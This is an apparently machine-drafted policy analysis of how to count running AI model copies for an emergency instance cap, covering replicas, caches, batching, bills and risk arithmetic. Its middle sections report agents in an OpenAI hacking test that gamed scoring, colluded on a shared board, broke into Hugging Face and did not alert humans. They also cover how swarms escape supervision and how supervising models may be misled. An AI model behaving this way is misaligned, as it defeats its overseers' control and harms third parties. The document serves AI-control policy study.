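# What counts as a running model instance when capping the number of AI copies

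## How one loaded model serves many conversations and agents

An instance cap limits how many copies of an AI model may run at the same time. A government might order one in an emergency, say after agents built on a model had begun to break into other companies' computers, or an AI company might impose one on itself. A cap would be a middle option between doing nothing and switching the model off. It works only if the people who give the order and the people who carry it out count the same thing, and with current systems they could easily fail to. A large language model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Groups of chips hold copies of these weights in memory, and each group answers many users at once. Some of these "users" are programs that start further programs. An order to halve the number of running copies therefore needs to specify which of these things to count.

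### What emergency proposals would limit

The best-known rules for advanced AI don't count anything at inference, when a finished model is run. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the thresholds in the EU AI Act (10²⁵ arithmetic operations spent on training) and a since-revoked US executive order (10²⁶), and found that neither covers inference. Ansari's survey treats the "inference call", roughly a single request to a model, as the thing to regulate instead of the training run.

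A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), comes closer to an instance cap. Introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, it would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after a serious incident, and a company that violated the order could owe up to $20 million a day. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, including throttling a system's "inference rate", "user access" or "compute allocation". The bill gives no unit for any of these three quantities. It covers systems whose development used computing that cost over $100 million, and it defines neither an instance nor a copy.

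Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November. The article also points to a gap in its coverage. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. But it followed a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models, by OpenAI's agents that began inside an internal test of an unreleased model. Any count made under the bill might therefore miss copies that a company runs only for itself.

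Lieu bases his case for intermediate steps on another episode, on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive over cybersecurity risks and Anthropic's two most powerful models went offline altogether. In an opinion piece, Lieu complained that officials had no options between inaction and a complete shutdown. His office says the bill would provide them, in steps that start with a slowdown. But a slowdown needs a number, and therefore a definition of what counts as a copy, which officials don't need in order to shut down every copy.

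Other bills use different units. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act uses the model, and would require a kill switch for every advanced one on sale in the United States; the Senate blocked his attempt to fast-track it in September, as reported in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, so its unit is closer to the company. The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses agents. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill calls for the national standards institute to provide ways to discover, track and control them, but WLRN does not list a cap on their number among its measures.

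Researchers who plan for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control, mostly target access and hardware. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies suspend or restrict access to the dangerous model while computing providers withhold the hardware it would need to spread. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) targets the data centres, networks, power, production and robots that a runaway system depends on. For accidental failures, he wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. An instance cap could be one, but he does not list it.

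In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND (2025) ask developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures and governments to track computing resources, again without specifying a unit for counting copies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, want emergency plans that are easy to enact. They borrow a definition of "AI system" that includes prompts and databases as well as weights. Under that definition, one set of weights with two different standing prompts might count as two systems.

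No proposal that defines a running instance, or that sets a limit as a number of them, has come to light.

### From weights to an answer

Before a model can answer requests, an operator must load its weights into the memory of accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that models run on. Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators split the weights across several that work together. For example, Meta's open model Llama 3 70B, which is small by frontier standards, has about 70 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, while the larger version of the A100, a common data-centre GPU, holds 80. A complete loaded copy of the model that can answer requests is called a replica.

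When traffic exceeds what one replica can handle, the operator loads the same weights on more machines and spreads the requests among them. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), a study for data-centre planners, calls each loaded copy a "model instance". In its simulation, the number of instances at any moment depends on how fast requests arrive and how many each instance can handle before answers become too slow, and it cannot exceed the number of machines in reserve.

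Software first splits the text of a request into tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and the replica then reads them. As *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for each token at every layer. The value carries the information at that position, and the key works like an index entry for it. When the model reaches a later token, it forms a query, compares it with all the earlier keys and draws in the values whose keys match best. Earlier keys and values do not change, so the replica stores them in a key-value cache and does not have to process the whole text again for every new word.

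The replica then generates the answer one token at a time. The chips can process many prompt tokens in parallel because they are all available at the start, but each token of the answer depends on the one before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the context (the text the model is working from), and the replica runs through all its layers again. A page of text takes several hundred of these steps.

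The cache takes up a lot of room. Beckmann and Butlin give the dimensions for Llama 3 70B: 80 layers, with 8 sets of keys and values in each, and 128 numbers in every key or value. That comes to

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 numbers per token,

or about a third of a megabyte at two bytes per number. A context of 5,000 tokens, around ten pages, then needs 1.6 gigabytes. The weights serve everybody, but every conversation needs a cache for its own text.

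### Batching

The accelerators have to read the model's weights from memory to produce even one token. Eight A100s can together read roughly 16 terabytes per second, so reading 140 gigabytes of weights takes about 9 milliseconds, whether they are serving one request or eighty. Reading the caches adds time that grows with the number of requests, but the time spent on the weights is large and fixed, so serving people one at a time is wasteful. A replica therefore processes requests in a batch, reading the weights once per step and using them to move every request forward by one token.

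Early systems finished one batch before starting the next, so short answers were held until the longest one was done, and new requests had to wait for the whole batch. Orca, a serving system that Gyeong-In Yu and colleagues presented in 2022, reschedules after every step, so a finished request leaves immediately and a waiting one takes its place. In 2023 Woosuk Kwon and colleagues described vLLM, an open-source server that wastes less memory and so fits more requests into a batch. It divides each cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory, much as an operating system does with pages.

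Both techniques are now routine. *Cap-and-Track* (2026), a paper on dispatching requests when capacity keeps shifting, ran its controlled experiments on a current version of vLLM behind the model server and gateway that its developers use in production. That model server already caps concurrent requests, rejecting any above a set number. The cap is meant to prevent overload, not dangerous behaviour, but it shows that working software already limits one of the units that could count as a running instance.

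In the experiments, the number of concurrent requests was also only a loose measure of the amount of work done. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a single A100, useful output on a classification task levelled off at 9.14 requests per second, and 8 concurrent requests were enough to reach 95% of that. Doubling the number to 16 would have increased output by at most about 5%.

### Why engineers call serving stateless

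Engineers usually call this arrangement stateless, even though each conversation has gigabytes of cache, because no replica holds anything the service cannot replace. Use does not change the weights. The text of a conversation is stored elsewhere, in a chat application's database or an agent's files, and the replica receives it again with each request. Any replica can rebuild the cache from that text, since the same weights applied to the same tokens give the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. Rebuilding a lost cache takes time and computation, but none of the conversation's text is lost.

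Operators keep caches between requests because rereading a long context takes a lot of computation. They often route a follow-up question to the replica that still has the relevant cache, but they can also send it to another replica. Beckmann and Butlin repeat an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which one conversation runs first in New York, then in Texas and then in California. One GPU can also work on many conversations in parallel.

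Beckmann and Butlin's terms are useful here, although they are asking which of these entities, if any, could be a mind, rather than how to cap them. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model over some period. A virtual instance is the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. They also discuss Chalmers's "thread", a series of virtual instances that handle one conversation in turn, as when a service switches from a standard model to a reasoning model partway through. A data-centre planner and a philosopher can therefore both count "instances" and reach totals that differ by a factor of several hundred.

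### Sessions, agents and subagents

A session is a series of requests that share one context. It can stay open for days, even while its user is asleep and no accelerator is working on it. A request in flight is one that the service has accepted but not yet finished.

An agent consists of the same parts plus a program called the harness. The model still only turns a context into more text. The harness reads that text, and if it specifies an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context and sends the model a new request. Repeating this cycle to pursue a task is called the agent loop. The harness also stores the agent's memory and determines which tools the agent has. While a ten-minute command runs, the model has no request from that agent to process, although the agent's task is still under way and the command may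 be doing something important.

One of an agent's tools may start another agent loop with its own context. The new loop is a subagent. A root agent is started by a person or an ordinary program. A replica receives and returns tokens in the same way whether the sender is a person, a root agent or a subagent three levels down.

### One deployment, seven counts

Suppose a company runs one model on 10 replicas of 8 accelerators each, and 4,000 contexts are open at a given moment. Of these, 3,000 are human chats. Only 300 of the chats have a request in flight, while the other 2,700 users are reading, typing or away. The remaining 1,000 contexts belong to 100 root agents and their 900 subagents, 9 per root agent. Of these agents, 500 have a request in flight and 500 are waiting for a tool or for one another. That gives 800 requests in flight, or 80 per replica. Each request receives 50 tokens per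 second, so the deployment generates 40,000 tokens per second.

This deployment is hypothetical, but its memory figures are calculated for a model the size of Llama 3 70B. Each replica runs on eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, leaving 500 for caches. The caches for 80 active contexts of 5,000 tokens each fit in that space, since together they need 131 gigabytes. Caches for all 400 open contexts on the replica would need 655 gigabytes, so some idle contexts have no cache on the accelerators until their users return.

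How many copies of the model are running?

| Answer | What the number counts | Who uses a unit like it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models, in the sense of one set of weights | Kennedy's bill |
| 10 | Replicas | *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* ("model instance") |
| 80 | Accelerators | Beckmann and Butlin ("physical instance", if each GPU counts separately) |
| 100 | Root agents | |
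| 800 | Requests in flight | *Cap-and-Track* (the server's request cap) |
| 1,000 | Agents, subagents included | |
| 4,000 | Open contexts | Beckmann and Butlin ("virtual instance") |

Each answer is defensible, but an order to halve the number of copies would have very different effects depending on which one the company chose. If copies are open contexts, the company can close 2,000 of the idle human chats, leaving all 1,000 agents running and output at 40,000 tokens per second. If copies are root agents, the company stops 50 of them, presumably along with their 450 subagents, and no human user is affected. If copies are replicas, the effect is harder to judge, because the remaining replicas can take over conversations from those that close. If the model itself is the unit, there is one copy, and the company can only run it or not run it, which is the choice Lieu complained about.

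A regulator could also give up on copies and limit the computing work itself, in tokens or arithmetic operations per second.

### Three tests for a unit

A unit for an emergency cap should be measurable, it should be enforceable, and it should follow the risk.

A unit is measurable only if two inspectors with the same access, counting at the same moment, would get the same number. They have to count at the same moment because these systems change often. In the production system behind *Cap-and-Track*, the number of worker programs changed 2,205 times in one month.

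A cap is enforceable only if the system has a point where the operator can refuse a new counted unit or stop an existing one, and where nobody can evade the limit by splitting or renaming the same activity. A server that rejects the 801st request has such a point, but a rule against "more than 100 agents" may not if one agent can do the work of ten under a single name.

A count follows the risk only if lowering it reduces the danger that prompted the order. Whether a unit of counting meets this test depends on which danger that is. An official who fears a thousand agents acting together would want to lower a different number than an official who fears a single agent with a great deal of computing power.

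## Which dangers grow with the number of copies

An official who orders fewer copies presumably fears something that only a large number of copies can do. At least five dangers fit that description, and they depend on different quantities, so a cap can halve one quantity and leave another unchanged.

| Danger | Quantity it depends on |
|---|---|
| The copies get through a great deal of harmful work | Total work, in tokens or arithmetic operations |
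| At least one copy does something seriously bad | The number of independent chances, and the probability of a bad act at each |
| Every copy fails in the same way | The number of copies that share the weights and meet the same trigger |
| Copies work together | Which agents can reach one another |
| People cannot keep up with what the copies do | Activity per human reviewer |

### Total work

Some harms grow roughly in proportion to the amount of work models do, such as the damage from searching thousands of companies' software for security flaws or writing fraudulent messages by the million. The number of agents is a poor measure of that work, because agents that count equally can produce very different amounts of text. An agent that generates text without a break at 50 tokens per second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, while one that spends nine-tenths of its time waiting for tools produces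 a tenth as much.

Splitting a fixed amount of work among more agents might still make it more effective. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, teams of up to four agents, and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in Minecraft. The members of each team shared a total computing budget equal to that of a single agent.

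On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely. Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a lone agent on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another read the news. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, agents working separately scored 70% lower than a lone agent. The number of agents had no statistically significant effect by itself, but it mattered in combination with other factors, chiefly how well a single agent already did. Once a lone agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, extra agents tended to make results worse. Overlap between the agents' work helped slightly more in larger teams, but this effect was weaker.

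These results suggest that an official worried about the volume of harmful work should look at the work itself rather than the number of agents sharing it. But the tasks were harmless and the teams were very small, and results from four agents can't show much about what several hundred would do.

### One bad act among many agents

An official might instead expect nearly all agents to behave and worry about the exception. If each agent has a probability *p* of committing a serious bad act during its run, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is

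1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents, which seems a realistic scale judging by Anthropic's own count, and *p* is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one serious bad act is then about 95%. An order to cut the number of agents to 15,000 would halve the expected number of bad acts, from 3 to 1.5, but would lower the chance of at least one only to about 78%. To get that chance below 5%, the company would have to go down to about 500 agents.

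Cutting *p* works as well as cutting *N*. If better safeguards made each agent ten times less likely to misbehave, the chance of at least one bad act among 30,000 agents would be 26%, the same as for 3,000 of the original agents. *p* must also be defined over a period of time, because an agent that runs for ten days has more opportunities to misbehave than one that runs for ten minutes. The number of opportunities is therefore closer to a count of risky actions, or of hours run, than to a count of agents.

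### The same failure in every copy

Copies that share weights are unlikely to fail independently. If an unusual instruction or situation makes one copy misbehave, it will probably make any other copy that encounters it misbehave too.

In the extreme case, all 30,000 agents fail together or none does. The chance of a bad act is then only 1 in 10,000, however many agents there are, but the expected number of failures is still 3 because all 30,000 would misbehave at once. Halving the number of agents would halve the size of the disaster without making it less likely. A company could get much the same protection without shutting down any agents by running 15,000 on each of two unrelated models. The chance of a mass failure would double to about 2 in 10,000, but it would most likely affect only half the agents.

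Real deployments fall somewhere in between, because agents with the same weights have different tasks and contexts, and the software picks tokens partly at random. If the 30,000 agents formed 100 sets of 300, and all the agents in a set failed together, there would be 100 independent chances of failure and about a 1% probability of at least one failure. An inspector cannot tell from the number of agents which of these cases applies.

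Some experimental evidence suggests that similar models make similar choices. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites negotiation experiments by Fan and colleagues in which agents with similar training settled on correlated strategies. The paper relates this result to its own finding that stronger models can leave a group worse off when resources are limited, presumably because agents that reason alike all go for the same resource at the same time.

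### Copies that work together

Agents can coordinate only if they can reach one another. *N* agents form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 1,200 agents that can all exchange messages form 719,400 pairs. If the operator divides them into ten isolated groups of 120, all the agents keep running but only 71,400 pairs remain, about a tenth as many. Stopping half the agents and leaving the other 600 connected would leave 179,700 pairs. Isolation therefore reduces the danger of coordination more than halving the number of agents does, but it doesn't change the headcount. An operator could detect it by counting linked groups instead of agents.

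### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on coordination comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises reconstructing the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

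OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. While looking, they found traces of one another in a software service they all used, and on 8 July one of them started a message board there. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most were looking for information about how the test was scored.

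The agents asked for help, shared results, divided up work and told one another to wait or stop. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. The investigators sampled 30 runs at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this agent. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

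Far fewer pairs of agents conversed directly than the number of possible pairs suggests. Wijk and colleagues identified 24,778 messages addressed to a particular agent or replying to one. Even if each had linked a different pair, they would cover under 4% of the 719,400 possible pairs. The investigators think their rule missed many such messages, but the gap exists mainly because the agents didn't need separate links. Every agent could read anything another posted on the board, so closing it would have cut nearly every connection at once.

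A cap on the number of agents launched would probably not have prevented the board. Other agents in the same test had begun leaving messages for one another elsewhere about five hours earlier, and the agent that started the main board did not know about those messages. OpenAI had also wiped an earlier board on 6 July, and a new one existed two days later. Running half as many agents barely changes the odds of an event that likely.

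The agents' failures were also far from independent. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 99.9%. The agents shared either a disposition not to report or an obstacle to reporting, and there is evidence for both. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others wrote that they had nobody to report to.

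Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the board's agents stopped at once, apparently because something outside the group had ended their runs. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators' software ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Activity against Hugging Face dropped well before the company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. This is the closest anyone has come to testing an instance cap on a live swarm, but it is hard to learn much from it because the coordinators disappeared along with the rest, and the attack had by then found little that helped the agents cheat.

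### What "1,200 agents" means

The investigators treated an agent as one run, with a single transcript of its actions and reasoning. OpenAI searched its transcripts for the board's address and found 1,196 that contained it. Counting names on the board would have been less reliable. Wijk and colleagues concluded that a name usually belonged to one agent, but there were cases of mistaken identity, and one agent admitted accidentally posting as another.

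The figure of 700 depends more on judgement. The investigators had a language model read the transcripts and mark every agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as searching for login details. Some of these agents may have taken part only briefly. The press has already conflated the two figures. Wright (2026), in *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation*, reports that roughly 1,200 bots hacked into Hugging Face.

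Both figures are also totals over several days, whereas a cap limits how many agents can run at once. Some of the board's early users had finished before OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, so fewer than 1,200 of its users were running at any one time. But a cap would also have counted the agents that never found the board, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands in parallel. An official therefore can't use either 700 or 1,200 to decide where to set a limit.

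Even with the company's help, a nearly complete count took three visits. The first two relied on about 285 selected transcripts, which turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The final set of about 1,300 came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's messages, but it included only a little over 90% of what they did there. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps because the computing environment reset. Some agents also communicated through other channels, which the investigators think carried a small minority of the traffic. The investigation did not cover message boards that agents had used in training since May, or a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

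### Does a larger group do better?

A lower cap may not always reduce the danger from coordination, because experiments do not show that groups of agents become steadily more capable as they grow. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) built a small artificial society to study how groups of agents form beliefs. Their software picks a national flag and gives each agent a random piece of it. Each agent guesses the country. A random agent then tells another its guess, and this repeats many times, with more exchanges for larger groups. The group's score is the share of agents that name the right country at the end.

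Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored highest with 16 agents and lower with more. Small groups often agreed on a single wrong answer. Large groups rarely did this, but their agents split into camps, one choosing the right country and another choosing a country with a partly similar flag.

Part of the explanation is which evidence the group happens to hold. If a random piece of the flag is decisive for a given country with probability *a*, the chance that nobody in a group of *N* has such a piece is (1 − *a*)^*N*. In one case Pavlova and Tanaka model, *a* is about 0.29 for the true country and 0.16 for the rival. A group of 4 then has a 25% chance of having no agent with decisive evidence for the true country, and a 50% chance of having none with decisive evidence for the rival. A group of 64 almost certainly has both kinds of agent, and neither can convert the other. Pavlova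 and Tanaka point out that this alone doesn't produce the peak. Their fuller model does reproduce it, by letting undecided agents lean towards one answer and using the evidence measured in each run.

They also tested how easy it is to correct a group. They gave an eighth of the agents a clear piece of the German flag, which meant 1 agent in a group of 8 and 16 in a group of 128. The average improvement was 40% in the small group and about 17% in the large one. An operator who tries to steer a swarm by correcting a fixed share of its members may therefore find it harder as the swarm grows.

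A cap that cuts a group from 128 agents to 16 could make the group better at whatever it is doing, and one that cuts it to 4 could make it more likely to agree on a mistake. Pavlova and Tanaka consider agreement on a falsehood more dangerous, because no agent is left to object. They see something similar in the Hugging Face incident. The agents there had a way to produce correct answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. The belief spread through the board, and the agents spent days of joint effort, including the attack, trying to get around a check that did not exist.

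However, it would not be safe to apply the number 16 to real deployments, as Pavlova and Tanaka warn. It comes from an old model playing a guessing game in which agents communicated privately in pairs, whereas the Hugging Face agents all read one board. When Pavlova and Tanaka let every agent see all the others' guesses, changing only the instructions on how to weigh those guesses raised the score from 0.54 to 0.81. They also cite related work in which agents answered separately and then voted, and results kept improving as the number of agents rose. How agents communicate seems to matter at least as much as how many there are.

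Kim and colleagues found something similar when they traced how mistakes spread. By their measure, separate agents whose outputs were joined together amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a lone agent, compared with 4.4 times for teams whose coordinator checked the work. But these figures measure the extra effort caused by errors. The teams' task failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents.

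Copies might still be able to coordinate after communication between them is cut. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of one model could coordinate in one-shot games with no messages, knowing only that the other players were the same model. The benchmark was the Nash equilibrium, at which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Several models beat that benchmark in most types of two-player game, especially when success meant picking the same option. They were much less reliable in team games, where most models scored below the benchmark when there were three options. Shared weights may therefore let a few copies coordinate without communicating, but on this evidence hundreds of copies would still need to communicate.

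### More activity than people can supervise

Supervision breaks down when agents do more than people can check. An operator can lower the ratio of agent output to review capacity by adding reviewers or removing agents, but in practice neither is enough to close the gap. The hypothetical deployment with 1,000 agents and 3,000 human chats generates about 3.5 billion tokens a day. Ten reviewers who each read 20,000 tokens an hour for eight hours would see 1.6 million of them, or about 0.05%. Halving the output would raise that share to 0.09%. Output would have to fall by about 95% for the ten reviewers to read even 1% of it.

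The Hugging Face investigators had the same problem after the fact. Their transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read at the same speed. So Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits to have agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check properly, and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

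GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Using copies of a model to supervise other copies allows more review, but if the problem is in the weights, the supervising copies may fail along with the ones they supervise.

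Heavy activity by many agents occasionally helps supervisors notice a problem. On 4 July, before the attack, agents used the shared software service so heavily that they caused an outage, which led OpenAI to open a security investigation. A smaller group doing the same things might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### If one agent is enough

A serious objection to capping any kind of headcount is that a single capable agent may be able to do the damage alone. The Hugging Face attack offers some support for this objection. On 10 July one agent found working login details for the site, and early the next morning the same agent found the first way into its systems. That afternoon another agent made a breakthrough that gave the group much deeper access. If individual runs can do that, a limit of 10,000 agents, or even ten, does not remove the danger. The experiments by Kim and colleagues also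 support the objection for tasks whose steps depend on one another. On those tasks, a single agent with the whole computing budget beat every kind of team.

The objection is stronger the more reliably a single agent succeeds. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pulling off an attack, a cap that cuts 30,000 independent agents to ten lowers the chance of a successful attack from 95% to 0.1%. One successful agent is still enough, but the operator needs to run a great many to have a good chance of getting one. If each agent succeeds half the time, ten agents still give a 99.9% chance of success, so the cap does almost nothing to prevent an attack. A given cap therefore protects less against this danger as models improve.

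It is hard to say where the Hugging Face agents stood on that scale. Only a few of the tens of thousands made the decisive discoveries, which suggests that success was rare. But those few built on what others had posted, so their success rate doesn't show how likely an agent working alone would be to succeed.

The incident also supports a second reply. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their chances at their own tasks, and only the remaining agents could use the results. A lone agent cannot do that. The researchers add that they don't know how hard these milestones were, that the group never achieved its main goal in the period they studied, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

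So a cap on copies can help against a model that rarely succeeds alone or that depends on a group. If a model can reliably do the damage in a single run, an official would have to restrict what each agent can access, such as networks and login details, or stop the model altogether.

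## Loaded copies and serving replicas

The replica, a complete loaded copy of the weights, is the most physical thing an official could count. It occupies expensive chips and draws power, so a company can't create or hide one just by renaming something. Beckmann and Butlin's "physical instance" is nearly the same idea.

A stored file of weights is not a replica, because it does nothing until software loads it. An accelerator usually holds only part of a large model. A server, the machine that houses the accelerators, often has eight of them, the number each replica in the hypothetical deployment uses. An official who counted servers there would probably also get 10, but only because a model of that size fills one server. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a shared academic cluster where a small compressed model runs on one GPU and each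 of the largest models fills a server of eight. The biggest commercial models run across many servers.

### Where one replica ends and another begins

When a model is split across several accelerators, the whole group counts as one replica, because no single accelerator can answer a request. The count is less clear when an operator uses different groups for different stages of the same request.

Reading a prompt requires a lot of arithmetic, while writing an answer mostly requires moving data to and from memory. Large operators therefore often use one group of accelerators to read prompts and another to write answers, and send the key-value cache from the first group to the second. As Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExpertPlex*, each group normally needs its own complete set of weights.

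Huawei serves its cloud customers with a system that reads prompts and writes answers on separate groups of chips. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes one production setup with 16 servers of 8 chips each, in which four groups of 16 chips read prompts and one group of 64 writes answers. An inspector would find five instances by counting complete sets of weights, but only one by counting groups that write answers. If ordered to go from five to three, the company could close two reading groups and keep all its writing capacity.

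Counting only the writing groups would close that loophole but open another, because operators can change how many machines are assigned to each role. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes doing this as demand changes. It is probably safer to count every complete set of weights, whatever its current role, and to require that reading and writing capacity fall together.

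Copies of mixture-of-experts models are even harder to count. Most of the weights in these models belong to many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Operators spread the experts over large clusters and duplicate the busiest ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, describes adding 32 extra experts for the reading stage, which runs in units of at least 32 GPUs. In a peak test at Huawei, 288 half-chips held 256 experts plus 288 spare copies, enough to duplicate every expert. Each half-chip also had its own copy of the attention layers, the part of the model that uses the key-value cache. An inspector could find 288 copies of the attention layers and about two of each expert, although they all ran as a single engine.

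That engine worked on 17,280 requests at once and produced about 345,000 tokens per second, more than eight times the output of the whole hypothetical deployment. With attention and experts on separate chips, Huawei ran 46,080 requests on 768 half-chips. If each of these engines counts as one replica, even a cap of one permits an enormous amount of activity. Counting this way would also encourage companies to build bigger replicas, which they sometimes have other reasons to do. The cost model in *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) can favour larger groups for generating answers, because each chip reads fewer expert weights per step. An official could count an oversized group as several ordinary replicas, but would first have to decide how big an ordinary replica is.

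Wu and colleagues' own design lets the reading and writing groups share the experts, which hold over 95% of the weights, so the groups need little more than one complete set between them instead of two. In their tests, the design handled up to twice as much traffic as separate groups within the same response-time targets. A company that adopted it could halve its number of replicas and still gain capacity.

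### Adapters, compressed copies and idle replicas

Many companies fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the base model behaves. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes a system for serving many adapters on one base model. A replica with 100 adapters is still one loaded copy of the base, and counting it as 100 would penalise a company for having many small customers. But an adapter can also make a model dangerous, for instance if someone trained it to remove safety behaviour. An order can ban such an adapter regardless of how many replicas serve it.

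Operators often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which lets more copies fit on the same chips but usually reduces accuracy. At half a byte per weight instead of two bytes, a 70-billion-weight model shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35. The eight accelerators that held one replica could then hold eight, one on each chip. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a model with 284 billion weights, which would take up 568 gigabytes at two bytes each, too much for the accelerators in the test machine. With the model's experts stored at half a byte per weight, the same machine served 64 requests at once.

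A compressed copy should count as a full one, since it can do nearly everything the original can. Even so, a company could use compression to weaken a cap by serving more contexts from each replica. Compressing the weights on an eight-accelerator replica would free 105 gigabytes for caches, enough for another 64 contexts of 5,000 tokens.

A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. It has different weights, so a cap on copies of the original would not cover it, although it may have learned the behaviour that worried the official. The order would have to mention distilled versions separately, and companies could dispute how much imitation makes one model a version of another.

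Some replicas are idle. Online services often hold enough GPUs for their busiest hours, as *ModelLess* (2026) explains, and many of those GPUs are idle the rest of the time. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for AI agents with over 1,000 replicas on more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but the GPUs' power use fell only to 80%.

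Idle replicas should count towards a cap because they can return to work almost immediately. *ePACT* (2026) describes standby replicas that finish their current requests and accept no new ones, but keep the weights in GPU memory so that they can restart without reloading. New replicas may also start quickly when the weights are not yet in GPU memory. Huawei's system keeps some weights in ordinary server memory and can start up to 64 new serving engines within seconds. A single count is therefore weak evidence of compliance, because a company could pass an inspection and exceed the cap a minute later.

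### Halving the replicas

A cooperative company can easily cap replicas, because the control often already exists. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a service on Amazon's cloud that automatically scales between one and eight single-GPU replicas. Lowering the maximum from eight to four would impose a cap.

A replica cap doesn't reduce activity in proportion to the replicas it removes. Suppose an official orders the hypothetical deployment to cut its replicas from 10 to 5. All 1,000 agents keep running, and the gateway sends the same 800 requests in flight to the remaining replicas, so each batch grows from 80 to 160 requests. If each request slows from 50 to 35 tokens per second, total output falls by 30%, from 40,000 to 28,000 tokens per second.

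These speeds are invented, but they are very close to a measurement by Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026). *PackServe* reports that roughly doubling the batch on one replica raised its tokens per second by 40.4%, counting only the time spent generating text. At that rate, half as many replicas would produce about 70% of the original output. Including the time the same chips spent processing prompts reduced the gain to 14.4%, which would leave about 57%. Halving the replicas might therefore cut output by 30% to 43%, depending on how much prompt text the agents process.

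To see how far an official would have to go to halve the output, assume that each step takes a fixed time plus a little more for every request in the batch. Tan and colleagues use a similar formula, with an extra term for context length. A line through the two invented speeds gives

step time = 11.4 + 0.107 × batch size, in milliseconds.

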